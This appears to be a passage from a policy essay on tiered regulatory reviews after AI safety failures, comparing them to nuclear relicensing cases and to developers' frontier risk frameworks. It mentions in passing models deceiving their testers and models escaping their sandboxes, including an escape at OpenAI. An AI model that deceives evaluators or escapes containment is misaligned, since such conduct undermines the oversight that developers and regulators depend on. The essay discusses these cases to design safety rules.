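The rule reserves the longest review for cases where earlier approvals are no longer reliable. If a model has been deceiving its testers, its good results on biology and manipulation are as doubtful as its results on hacking. A capability trigger alone does not cast doubt on all the other results. The rule would also give staff less reason to hide small faults, because these would lead to short halts.

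A complete AI standard does not exist yet, so regulators could not apply the top tier properly. In the meantime, they could require a new assessment of all the serious risks that developers already recognise, which is roughly what the EU's code of practice requires of a company that finds its risks unacceptable. Reviewers would also need the power to move a case to a higher tier if a limited search found serious faults, as the NRC did when it expanded the checklist at Davis-Besse.

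Automatically requiring full relicensing after a repeated failure is more doubtful. A strict rule might have required it after the escape at OpenAI in September 2026, but a complete review of Astra's biological risks would not have closed the gap through which another model escaped.

The main weakness of a tiered rule is that developers will dispute the classification. A company that could restart in a month under one tier and in a year under another has a strong incentive to call a failure isolated. At San Onofre, the dispute over whether Edison's plan was a repair or a licence amendment took months that the company could not spare. AI policies would also leave much to dispute. Pistillo notes, for example, that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon meant in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

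Honest people can also choose the wrong tier. OpenAI's July 4 service outage looked like a local fault with a known cause, so it would probably have gone into the lowest tier under this rule, even though it was part of a much wider problem.

Regulators could reduce these disputes by basing the tiers on easily checked facts. Pistillo quotes British government advice that companies should define thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. For example, a tier could depend on whether a model reached a computer outside its sandbox rather than on whether the failure was "isolated", which is harder to test. The rule could also put every unclear case in the middle tier until an outside body decided otherwise, so that a developer would gain nothing by prolonging the argument.

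Lifland expects contested decisions about blocking training to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, although he would rather have the government make them than the companies. He sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies can use for AI research. An inspector could enforce such a limit without deciding what kind of trigger had occurred, but a developer could not use it to determine when a halted run was safe to restart.
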